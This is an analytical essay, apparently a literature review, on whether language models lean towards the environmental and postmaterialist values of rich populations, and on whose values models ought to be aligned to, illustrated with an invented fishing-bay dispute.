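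Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and similar human raters, and the differences to post-training. That seems plausible, though a map can't confirm it. More important for postmaterialism, most of the disagreement he describes was about religion and authority, so models can differ a lot in outlook while sharing a lean towards self-expression.

### Does the skew persist in newer models?

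*Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper on this subject, found that GPT's answers were unusual compared with those of people anywhere, but came closest to those of WEIRD populations. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that the resemblance on the World Values Survey was greater for countries culturally closer to the United States.

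IT Brief UK reports that Atari's team later repeated the work with newer models and Spanish translations, and the results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the original results came from asking the questions in English. Atari suggested that the composition of the training data and the human feedback were responsible.

Haslett and colleagues tested whether the skew comes from American developers by comparing ten Chinese models with ten American ones. They asked the models World Values Survey questions about whether 19 actions, such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, can be justified. Both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The difference between the groups was statistically detectable, but only about a tenth as large as the overall lean towards Americans. Chinese prompts and personas reduced the lean only slightly.

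A comparison between two countries can't show that wealth is the reason, since Americans and Chinese people differ in many other ways. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) is broader, covering ten models, 63 questions and 11 languages. In every language, the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All four are rich, and Japan's inclusion fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the resemblance extends beyond the West. But the models didn't match these countries on everything. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.

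Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models up to GPT-5 with 66 countries and regions on 144 questions. They asked each model what percentage would choose each option, and calculated alignment as one minus the Wasserstein distance. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897), closely followed by Chile (0.895), then Slovakia and Mongolia. It was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

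Wealth alone doesn't explain why Chile and Mongolia rank highly. They may do so because their people's answers are close to the world average, which would put them close to any model that gives moderate answers. Liu and colleagues checked for this by measuring how close each country was to the average of all the human answers. DeepSeek-R1 was further than that average from Chileans, Slovaks and Mongolians, and from the people of most developing countries. It was about as close as the average to Americans, and closer than the average to the people of some developed countries. A modest tilt towards rich countries therefore remains after the correction.

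Newer models also seem much better at answering as people from another country. These are the alignment scores from the same study, with prompts in English:

| Model | China, no country named | China, told to answer as Chinese | Germany, no country named | Germany, told to answer as German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.913 |

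The instruction barely improved GPT-3.5's match with China, as Qi and colleagues' results would suggest. With GPT-5, it reduced the difference between Germany and China from 0.048 to 0.018. Writing the prompt in Chinese or German usually improved the match further, but it helped GPT-5 very little when the prompt already included the instruction.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) found something similar with four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the prompt named one of 40 countries, the models generally placed that country close to its most recent position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Current models therefore contain a good deal of information about how values differ between countries, so a lack of information about non-Western populations can't fully explain their default answers.

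The models' placements lagged several years behind the latest surveys. If their environmental attitudes lag too, models may look greener than Germans partly because they reflect German opinion from before the recent decline in environmental concern.

### Universalism and the nature items

Tests based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values address nature more directly. One of Schwartz's ten basic values is universalism, which combines tolerance, concern for the welfare of all people and protection of nature. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tend to favour universalism and benevolence (care for the people close to you) over power and achievement.

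In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave four models from 2023 (Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) a 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. The researchers ran the questionnaire ten times per model and compared the averages with the median of 49 cultural groups, based on more than 53,000 people. All four models rated universalism higher than the human median, and power and achievement lower.

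This questionnaire has three items each for tolerance, concern for others and nature, so it can score them separately. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues scored all three, but their written conclusions are about universalism as a whole, and a high total could have little to do with nature. A model that scored 0.6 points above people on tolerance and on concern for others, but the same as people on nature, would still score 0.4 points higher on universalism. A model trained to treat all users fairly could plausibly have that profile.

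The older, 40-item version of the questionnaire scores only ten broad values, so items about caring for nature count towards the same universalism score as items about justice and equality. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used this version with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and gives an item about caring for nature as its example of universalism.

Another difficulty is that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked each model to rate how well the items matched the personality its creators wanted it to have. The answers may describe what the model had learned about its developer's intentions rather than values absorbed from the public. The models did act consistently with their ratings, at least in two mental health dilemmas. In one, all four models chose universalism over power every time.

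It is also unclear whether these profiles are postmaterialist. Schwartz's value of security covers personal safety and a stable society, which is close to what Inglehart's materialists want. Three of the four models rated security lower than people did (GPT-3.5 was the exception, on stability in society), which fits the inheritance explanation. But the review reports that models lean towards security and conformity as well as universalism. That would combine concern for nature or fairness with the materialist priorities that postmaterialists are supposed to have left behind.

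### From a general skew to a skew on nature

A model can resemble rich populations on some subjects and not on others. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether various actions can be justified, in the languages of each country's own survey. Overall, the model matched WEIRD countries best. Its answers on abortion, divorce and similar personal questions clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. But it was stricter than people in most countries, rich or poor, about cheating on taxes, taking bribes and avoiding fares, and it was generally more accepting of political violence than the people surveyed.

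The same model answered all of those questions, which came from one section of the survey and used the same format. If the model's general resemblance to rich countries doesn't predict its view of fare dodging, we can't rely on that resemblance to predict its view of forests. The strict answers on bribes and taxes may be a closer parallel to the environmental ones, since in both cases many models go further than the people they are supposed to resemble.

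Researchers could test nature directly by measuring how much a country's wealth matters for each question. For country *c* and question *q*, they would fit

distance = *a*_q + *b*_q × ln(income of country *c*)

A negative *b* means the model is closer to richer countries on that question. If the model's general resemblance to rich populations extends to nature, *b* should be about as negative for the World Values Survey's question on the environment versus growth and jobs as for questions on religion or family. If *b* is close to zero for the environment question, the resemblance probably doesn't extend to views of the environment.

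We can use existing answers to that question to estimate roughly how much a general skew could explain. Across the nearly 60 countries in Whiteley's study, 57 percent of people put the environment first. Kaya's figures were 70 percent for Germany and 59 percent for the United States. A model that fully matched German opinion would be 13 points above Whiteley's average, but one that matched American opinion, which models resemble most often in these tests, would be only 2 points above it.

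Copying one of these populations also couldn't make a model greener than that population. Most of the models that Kunkel and colleagues tested were greener than the average German, so a general skew towards rich countries leaves at least that excess unexplained.

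## Other sources of a pro-nature skew

Four other explanations could account for models being greener than even a rich country's public:

- Educated people and activists write more about nature than their neighbours do, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and models learn from what they write.
- Scientific and official documents report environmental damage as fact.
- Post-training rewards caring, socially approved answers.
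- A green answer costs the model nothing.

All four could be partly true, and so could the inheritance explanation. But they predict different results, and a few studies already help to tell them apart.

### Text by people who write a lot about nature

A model could reproduce its sources perfectly and still be greener than the public if the people most committed to the environment write more about it. In the 2024 German survey, the most committed group made up 14 percent of the public and averaged 8.7 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the public as a whole. If each member of that group wrote five times as much about the environment as each person outside it, the group would produce about 45 percent of the text on the subject, and the average view in that text would be about 7.5.

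If these writers are mostly postmaterialists in rich countries, this is a narrower version of the inheritance explanation. It is a rival explanation only if graduates and campaigners in Kenya or Indonesia have the same effect. If so, in every country models should be closer to educated and politically active people than to their compatriots, and national wealth should matter little among people with the same education.

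A model might absorb activists' beliefs even from text that never states them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gave ten models extra training on people's reactions to situations, and the models then chose the underlying beliefs more often. Emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not have this effect. Angry posts about a felled forest could have a similar effect to the reactions, but because the experiment used targeted training, it can't show how much such posts matter among everything else on the web.

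Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted how often training documents support or oppose more environmental protection, such as climate action and limits on emissions. They sampled documents from several open datasets and had another model classify them:

| Training data | Support | Oppose | Support, as a share of documents that took a side |
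|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (pretraining, Pythia) | 1,061 | 313 | 77% |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining, Falcon2) | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| Dolma (pretraining, OLMo 2) | 1,513 | 376 | 80% |
| Dolmino (late pretraining, OLMo 2) | 2,664 | 558 | 83% |
| Example conversations (post-training, OLMo 2) | 304 | 9 | 97% |
| Preference data (post-training, OLMo 2) | 1,312 | 73 | 95% |

For the newer OLMo 3, the example conversations were again significantly greener than the pretraining text, but the preference data was not.

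A model trained on this text could easily favor nature before any post-training. But the counts don't distinguish documents by who wrote them. A ministry's press release, a village's petition against a mine and an Oslo columnist's essay would all count as support. The sample was also limited to English. The study therefore makes it more likely that training text is a source of the skew, but it doesn't show whether this is because the writers are rich, educated or scientifically informed.

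### Education, income and country in Europe

The best evidence on education comes from a study at Ghent University. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They used 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, asked each model every question 20 times in English, and took its most common answer. They left out questions that any of the models always refused. For each remaining question,

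closeness = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of options)

On a question with five options, someone who answers one step away from the model scores 0.8. Each person's closeness to a model is their average score over the questions.

People with more education and higher incomes were closer to the models, with a noticeable jump between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. People who felt most comfortable on their household income were 0.0385 closer than those who struggled most, which is about a fifth of a step on a five-option question. People with a strong interest in politics were closer than those with none. These results fit the idea that models learned from educated, politically engaged writers. The results for internet use fit it less well, because people who spent the least time online were closer than average, as were people living on farms or in the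 countryside.

People whose families had fewer financial difficulties during their childhood were closer to the models, which fits Inglehart's theory in particular. But this comparison doesn't hold other characteristics constant, and people with secure childhoods probably tend to have more education and higher incomes as adults.

Country mattered more than any single social characteristic. Swedes were the closest and Bulgarians the furthest, with a gap of 0.09. To check whether this was because, for example, Sweden has more graduates, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, but the differences hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

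Bulgarians are still further from the models than Swedes with similar characteristics, which counts against the idea that models simply reflect educated people everywhere. Wealth may not be the reason, since the two countries also differ in their history and media. Qi and colleagues did find that national income was the best predictor of closeness to the model, but they used only one old model.

None of these results is specific to nature. The survey asks about caring for nature, worry about climate change and personal responsibility for reducing it, but the closeness score combines these with trust, gender equality, gay rights and many other topics. The balance between country and social characteristics also depended on the questions. On the 21 items from Schwartz's values questionnaire, which include caring for nature, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models.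 The climate questions aren't among those items, so country could matter more for a model's views on climate than for its views on nature. The researchers have published their code, so someone could repeat the analysis for the environmental questions alone.

### Documents that report damage as fact

A model that learns to predict scientific papers, government reports and encyclopedia articles will learn that fish stocks are shrinking and the climate is warming. On many survey questions, answers that reflect this knowledge count as pro-nature. If doubt about the science is more common among the public than in these documents, the model will look greener than the public, whatever its values.

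If this explanation is right, models should exceed people most on beliefs, less on worry and least on willingness to make sacrifices. A few of the largest models Kunkel and colleagues tested fit the first part of this pattern, scoring high on opinions but rather low on feelings. But most of the models scored above the German average on both.

A sharper test would ask models about fears that environmental campaigners hold but scientists don't share. Many campaigners distrust genetically modified crops, for example, though major scientific reviews have found them as safe to eat as conventional ones. A model trained mainly on the campaigners' writing should express the same distrust, while one trained mainly on the reviews should express less concern than the campaigners do, and perhaps less than the public does.

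Facts also can't settle what to do about the bay. A stock assessment may show that the families catch fish faster than the fish can breed, but not whether the families or the trawlers should bear the burden of stopping. If a model consistently recommends the option that is harder on the families, even when the other would restore the stock just as fast, the scientific documents can't be the only reason.

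### Training that rewards caring answers

Developers train models to be helpful, kind and harmless, and caring about nature may sound like part of being kind. Different kinds of care also seem to overlap in models' language. An early test, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023), found little bias towards particular values in ChatGPT's text, but some blending of socially oriented ones. Training a model to care about its users might therefore also make it sound more caring towards nature.

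If so, models should become greener during post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the stances of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models changed during this stage. The models answered open-ended questions on 11 topics, including climate change, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came when the models learned from example conversations. The study used two sets of these, neither meant to teach values. One was mostly neutral on these topics and made the models more neutral. In the other, 67 percent of the relevant examples were supportive, and training on it made the models more supportive.

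The models then learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The results for climate change suggest that this stage did change values, although Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changed them very little. Average support for climate action rose by 20 and 27 percentage points with two of the training methods, but by only 1 point with the third. The increases were larger than those for abortion or immigration. The replies in this dataset were rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so ordinary preference data may push models towards supporting climate action without anyone intending it. Nearly all of the increase came from model replies that had been neutral, so the training may have made the models more likely to take a side without changing which side they favoured.

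Studies disagree about how much of the skew exists before post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave an American election survey to three base models (models before post-training) and their finished versions. The base models were near the political centre, while the finished ones were close to strong Democrats. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions on most issues, including environmental protection. These findings may be compatible, because base models often fail to follow instructions, and inconsistent answers pull their average towards the middle. Post-training could then strengthen an existing lean and make it more consistent.

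Post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning led Llama to give more weight to people's preferences over cultural norms, but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek and Mistral. If post-training is why most models are pro-nature, developers must be rewarding pro-nature answers more consistently than they reward answers that favor either preferences or norms.

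People often give survey answers that make them look good, and models seem to do the same. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight models' questionnaire scores with how likely the models were to give various replies to everyday requests. Human raters had helped link each reply to particular values. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly (average correlation 0.74), but the correlation between questionnaire scores and everyday replies was only about 0.3. Models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item measured but almost never which value an everyday reply expressed.

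Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Scores for caring, prosocial qualities rose in 11 of 12 questionnaire comparisons, but in everyday replies they rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning made the models' answers depend more on which value an item measured, but only when the wording made that value obvious. On the original items, the value explained 42 percent of the variation in scores before tuning and 61 percent after. On items with less obvious wording, it explained 45 percent both before and after.

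Post-training could therefore make a model's survey answers greener without having the same effect on its advice to the fisheries office. Kunkel and colleagues found that models with greener opinions gave greener household advice, but questions about flying and eating meat are also easy to recognize as environmental. Song's team tested universalism as a whole, so researchers still need to repeat the test with items about nature.

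The way someone asks a question could strengthen the effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that even before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B had components that carry a stated opinion into its answer. After post-training, the strongest of these had more than twice as much influence. If a question implies that the person asking wants to protect the bay, a model's agreement may be weak evidence of the model's own lean.

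### Answers that cost nothing

A model never has to pay for what it agrees to. This could explain why models accept large sacrifices for nature, but not why they rate environmental problems as more serious than people do, because ratings cost people nothing either. Researchers can separate the two by calculating

extra generosity = (model − people on costly questions) − (model − people on ratings)

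with all scores on the same scale. Suppose a model is 1 point greener than people on ratings and 3 points greener on costly questions. Its extra generosity is 2 points. If it is also 2 points more generous than people about shortening hospital waiting times, it is probably neglecting costs in general, and nature has nothing to do with it.

Neglect of cost could explain why the three models in Jaung's study put higher prices on nature than people did, since other models also overpriced refundable hotel bookings. But it doesn't explain by itself why Jaung's gap was largest in Western countries. It also fits poorly with the carbon prices that Kunkel and colleagues collected, most of which were well below the official estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

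### A study that could decide between them

A single study could test all five explanations if it gave the same questions to models and people:

1. Choose models with public versions from before and after post-training, such as OLMo 3. Add the best commercial models, for which only the finished version may be available.
2. Ask about Inglehart's four national goals, local pollution, distant nature and costly trade-offs. Write each nature question in an obvious and a less obvious way, and match each environmental trade-off with one about something else at the same price.
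3. Ask in several languages, including some spoken mainly in poorer countries. Vicario and colleagues found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries, so a translated prompt can't stand in for a country's people.
4. Present the questions to both versions of a model as a partly completed survey form, and read the probabilities of the options. For the finished models, also collect dozens of replies with reasoning, as Libovický recommends.
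5. Survey people in rich, middle-income and poor countries in the same year, with enough graduates and non-graduates in each to compare them.

For each set of questions and each version of a model, the researchers could then fit

closeness = *a* + *b* × ln(national income) + *c* × (has a degree) + *d* × (number of postmaterialist goals chosen)

The inheritance explanation predicts that *b* and *d* will be positive on the nature questions. If educated writers anywhere are the source, *c* should be positive and *b* close to zero. Closeness can mislead when a model is greener than everyone, because the greenest group will then be the closest whatever the model learned from. The researchers would therefore also need to compare the pattern of answers across all the measures:

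| Measure | Inheritance | Educated and activist writers | Scientific and official documents | Rewarded caring answers | No cost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four national goals | Like rich populations | Like graduates and activists | No clear lean | More postmaterialist after post-training | No prediction |
| Local pollution | Less concern than in poor, polluted countries | As much concern as local campaigners | Concern follows measured harm | High concern if the wording is obvious | Same as people |
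| Distant nature | Like rich populations | Greener than any national average | Strong beliefs, less worry | High concern if the wording is obvious | Same as people |
| Costly trade-offs | Like rich populations | Like activists | Close to official damage estimates | Generous to any good cause | Generous with everything until the prompt sets a budget |
| Before post-training | Already green | Already green | Already green | Little or no skew | No clear prediction |
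| Different languages | Similar lean in all | Depends on who writes in each | Nearly the same in all | Nearly the same after post-training | Nearly the same in all |
| Closest people | Rich countries, at every level of education | Graduates and activists in every country | People who trust science | No particular group | No particular group on costly questions |

Existing studies fill only some of these cells. Ceron and colleagues found that a base model favoured environmental protection before any post-training, and Bhatia and colleagues found that support for climate action could rise considerably afterwards. Models' general values were closest to those of educated, well-off Europeans in the Ghent study and to those of people in rich countries in Qi's. On costly trade-offs, Jaung found high prices, while Kunkel and colleagues found low carbon prices. The German questions in the Kunkel study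 also partly cover distant nature.

The row on local pollution is nearly empty. Researchers have asked models about the four goals, but mostly as one of ten inputs to the Inglehart–Welzel map, which doesn't show the answers to individual questions. Reporting those answers separately, for a base model and its finished version, would be an easy first step.

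## Choosing the population a model is aligned to

A study that traced models' concern for nature to its source still wouldn't tell developers whose values a model ought to have. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that this is a political problem. Thoughtful people disagree about what matters, and evidence and reasoning would probably not win them all over to one moral theory, even a true one. A developer that built such a theory into a model would be imposing it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them:

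- Look for principles that people across the world already support, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the main example.
- Ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device in which nobody knows what position in society they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a poor fisher would be wary of a rule that makes poor fishers pay for everyone else's benefit.
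- Let people settle the principles by discussing and voting on them.

Anyone who looks for shared support or holds a vote has to decide whose support or votes count. Developers could count a model's current users, people in the country where it is being used, everyone in the world, each country equally, or the people a decision burdens. They could also use a standard that doesn't depend on opinion.

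### Users, countries and people

The choice can change a model's target in unexpected ways. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's people | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of the model's users | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the world's countries | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Call environmental damage a "very serious problem" | 50% | 60% | 70% |
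| Would pay higher taxes to protect the environment | 45% | 35% | 25% |

The target for each question is the average of the three groups' answers, weighted by their shares. If users are the reference population, the target for "very serious" is 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 55 percent. These are the targets for each way of weighting:

| Reference population | "Very serious problem" | Would pay higher taxes |
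|---|---|---|
| Current users | 55% | 40% |
| All countries equally | 60% | 35% |
| The world's people | 64% | 31% |

Moving from users to the world's people makes the target greener on seriousness and less green on taxes. "Add poorer countries" therefore doesn't mean "make the model less green". (The tax question favours people who can afford to say yes, and a question about a share of income could give the opposite result.)

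Whether a model counts as too green also depends on the weighting. Suppose a model answers "very serious" 62 percent of the time and agrees to higher taxes 36 percent of the time. Its answers show too much concern and too little support for higher taxes to match its users, but slightly too little concern and too much support for higher taxes to match the world's population.

But a model that always gives the most common answer would say "very serious" and refuse the taxes whichever of these three populations it was aligned to.

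Aligning a model to its users makes sense because they rely on its answers and developers already collect their feedback. But a model's advice also affects people who never use it, possibly including the families whose bay it recommends closing. The user base also depends on who can afford the product, so a price cut in India could change the values the model is aligned to even if nobody's own values changed.

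The country of use is a natural choice for questions that national governments decide, such as fishing rules, because citizens can argue about those rules and vote out the people who made them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows that the right principles for a model may vary somewhat with local customs and contexts. Gabriel also sees the appeal of using each society's own principles of justice, but gives three reasons why they aren't enough. Some societies widely support practices that oppress people, decent societies can still come into conflict over what is right, and a global technology may be hard to divide along national lines. The second problem is worse for environmental questions because fish and smoke cross borders, so a country that tolerates overfishing can deplete its neighbour's stocks.

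Weighting by world population treats every person equally, which suits problems like climate change that affect everyone. But it gives India and China together more than a third of the weight, and gives almost none to a small island state that may lose its fish or land to a changing ocean.

Counting countries equally, much like voting in the United Nations General Assembly, would protect that island state. But it would also give each person in Iceland several thousand times the weight of each person in India. Researchers use this weighting whenever they treat each country as one data point, as in most of the correlations between national wealth and environmental concern. That is reasonable for studying countries, but much harder to defend for deciding whose wishes a model should follow.

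### Who pays for a fishing ban

None of these choices of population gives extra weight to people with more at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a fair procedure should respect claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, the fishing families should have more say about their bay than people who would barely notice its closure.

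Suppose the bay has 200 fishing families, each living on 4,000 euros a year, and 9,800 other households, each living on 10,000. Closing half the bay for five years would cost each fishing family 1,000 euros a year. Each of the other households would gain the equivalent of 25 euros a year from tourism and from knowing that the wildlife is recovering.

If every household votes for its own interest, 98 percent support the closure. The closure also passes a simple cost-benefit test, because the fishing families lose 200,000 euros a year and the other households gain 245,000. The average household is 4.50 euros better off, but the fishing families lose a quarter of their income.

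The result changes if well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Each family's loss is then −ln(0.75), or about 0.29, while every other household gains ln(1.0025), or about 0.0025. The total loss is 57.5 and the total gain is 24.5, so the closure does more harm than good.

This also shows how hard it is to weight people by their stakes. The families lose the vote if we measure stakes in money, which gives them 45 percent of the total, but win it if we measure well-being, which gives them 70 percent. A bigger loss also isn't always a stronger claim. The owners of industrial trawlers would lose money under many fishing rules too, and a coal company has a great deal at stake in climate policy. A survey can't determine which losses deserve weight, so someone has to decide.

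Leaving the bay open does harm too, and if the fish run out, much of it will fall on the families' children. Gabriel distinguishes what people want from what is in their interest, and a family that opposes every limit may be misjudging its own interest. But a family with no savings may understand the danger and still be unable to survive five lean years. Even if each family later earned an extra 400 euros a year from the recovered stock, it would need more than twelve years to make up the 5,000 euros it had lost. An older fisher might never get the money back, and a deckhand who left to find other work wouldn't.

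Compensation could solve much of this problem. If each of the other households paid a tax of about 20 euros a year to the families, nobody would lose and most people would still gain. But this depends on people being willing to pay, and asking them whether to close the bay doesn't measure that. Many of the 98 percent might support the closure but refuse the tax.

The families might prefer a ban on trawlers, which would let them keep fishing, but a model aligned to average support for "protecting the bay" couldn't distinguish between the two policies. Before recommending anything, a more useful adviser would list who gains and loses under each policy and ask the office whether it can pay compensation.

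### Human rights

Rights can protect the families from being outvoted. If the closure would leave them without enough food, the number of other households that support it doesn't matter. Rights also have support in many cultures, which makes them Gabriel's main example of principles that people can share for different reasons.

The weakness of human rights as a standard is that they leave most environmental questions open. Gabriel points out that rights against being harmed have wide support but don't determine which goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't mention the environment, although later charters in Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia do. Even a right to a healthy environment wouldn't settle how much of a bay to close.

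Aligning a model more closely with poorer or less democratic countries might also make it less respectful of rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this by giving five models the World Values Survey. They ranked countries by how closely each model matched their people's answers, and correlated this ranking with each WEIRD trait. Three models then judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration:

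| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "Rich" | Answers judged to violate rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.15 | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD of the five, and better than Llama 3. The models also differ in size, quality and post-training, any of which could explain the small gaps. All five have similar correlations with "Rich", so national wealth barely distinguishes them.

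Some of the violations are doubtful as well. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But the question asks what happens in a country's elections, so the answer doesn't express approval. The judging models were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were therefore assessing their own answers along with the others'. (In a check of 150 answers, the judges agreed with the researchers' final verdicts 91 percent of the time.)

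Models' other answers show that the underlying worry is reasonable. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man, a view Zhou and colleagues found to be more common in less WEIRD countries. A developer could avoid importing such views by choosing a separate reference population for each subject. For example, a model can learn from Kenyans how to weigh a forest against farmland without adopting the average Kenyan answer about whether a man should always know where his wife is.

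### Scientific limits and nonhuman life

A fish stock can collapse no matter how people vote, so there is good reason to base some of a model's advice on scientific limits. The best-known global limits are the planetary boundaries, which cover nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues in *Position* that AI developers should treat ecological limits as design constraints instead of considering them only through their effects on people.

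Gaffney and colleagues made a related proposal, "Earth alignment", in 2025. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists its three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. People everywhere, especially in low-income regions, should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability. AI should also support social trust and reliable information. The proposal is mainly for governments, companies and investors, so it concerns what people build and use AI for more than the values in a model's answers. Still, under its second criterion, meeting an ecological goal isn't enough if poor people are left out.

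People still have to decide how to share what a limit allows. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) explains that planetary boundaries were meant for the whole Earth, and that dividing them among countries requires a principle of fairness, such as equality or responsibility for past damage. The same goes for the bay. Suppose it can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes a year, but the families take 60 and the trawlers 90. They could meet the limit if everyone cut their catch by a third, leaving the families 40 tonnes and the trawlers 60. They could also meet it if the trawlers made the whole cut because they can most easily bear the loss, leaving the families 60 tonnes and the trawlers 40.

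Measuring only ecological results can hide which population a model is aligned to. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of drones that reduce pesticide use. They succeed by that measure, but most small farmers can't get them, so the drones help large farms take over more land.

Any human population chosen for alignment also excludes animals. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, suggest that aligning AI only with human values may be a mistake, since animals, species or ecosystems may matter for their own sake. AI ethics has paid them little attention. Pérez-Ortiz cites analyses in which only 16 to 26 percent of ethics guidelines explicitly addressed nonhuman life, sustainability or ecosystems. Baum and Owe also suspect that models pick up a bias towards humans from ordinary language. If they are right, a model could be more pro-nature than the public and still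 give animals too little weight.

Baum and Owe acknowledge that alternatives to human values may be hard to put into practice. One difficulty is that environmental ethicists disagree about what has value for its own sake. A person who cares about individual animals may oppose killing the rats on an island, while one who cares about species may support it to save the seabirds. People also have to speak for the fish, and those most eager to do so may be the same educated campaigners whose influence on models worried the objector at the fisheries meeting.

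### Where a value came from and whether it is right

Even if the objector is right that the model has rich people's values, the bay might still need protection. Rejecting a view just because of its source is the genetic fallacy. If a wealthy birdwatcher tells the families that the terns are disappearing, the birdwatcher's income doesn't affect whether the claim is true. The families' view of the closure comes partly from their need to earn a living, which doesn't make it wrong either.

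A value's origin can still affect how much weight someone's agreement deserves. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to question whether we have good grounds for them. The idea is that if we would have held a belief whether or not it was true, our holding it is poor evidence for it. Suppose models favour conservation only because campaigners write so much of the text about it. The models would then have agreed with whoever wrote the most, so thirty models that recommend the closure don't count as thirty independent opinions. That removes one reason to trust their advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

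Matching a population accurately doesn't make a model's values right. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. People may also adapt to hardship and ask for less than they deserve, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a family that has never had clean water may rate a dirty river as a minor problem, and a model that copied that rating would make a cleanup less likely.

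The origin of a model's values matters most for legitimacy, meaning whether anyone had the right to impose those values. A neighbour may know better than you how to spend your wages, but that doesn't give them the right to do it. Gabriel argues that a democratic process can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone can't. The families can vote against a minister who closes the bay, but not against a company that trains a model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes AI companies as exercising "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define appropriate behaviour for a global audience.

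This complaint doesn't depend on the inheritance explanation, because the families would have had no more say if the model's concern for nature came from scientific papers or from rules written by the developer's staff. The complaint is weaker when an accountable official treats the model's answer as one opinion among several, and stronger when officials routinely follow the model's recommendations.

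### Representing people who disagree

After choosing a population, developers must still decide how a model should represent it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining people's preferences, explains that the usual methods of training on human feedback reduce conflicting judgements to a single score for each reply. If 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that recommends the closure and 40 percent prefer one that recommends a trawler ban, a common formula scores the first reply higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A model trained only to maximize the score would recommend the closure every time, and the 40 percent would have no influence on its answers.

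One alternative is to match the spread of opinion, so that 60 percent of the model's answers favour the closure. A researcher simulating a survey would want this, but it would be strange in an adviser, because the fisheries office could get opposite recommendations on different days. (*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* makes a moral case for some randomness in automated decisions. A lottery might be fair across hundreds of similar cases, but this decision concerns a single bay.) The model could instead give one answer that describes the main views and who holds them. It would still need a reference population to decide which views to include and how much space to give them.

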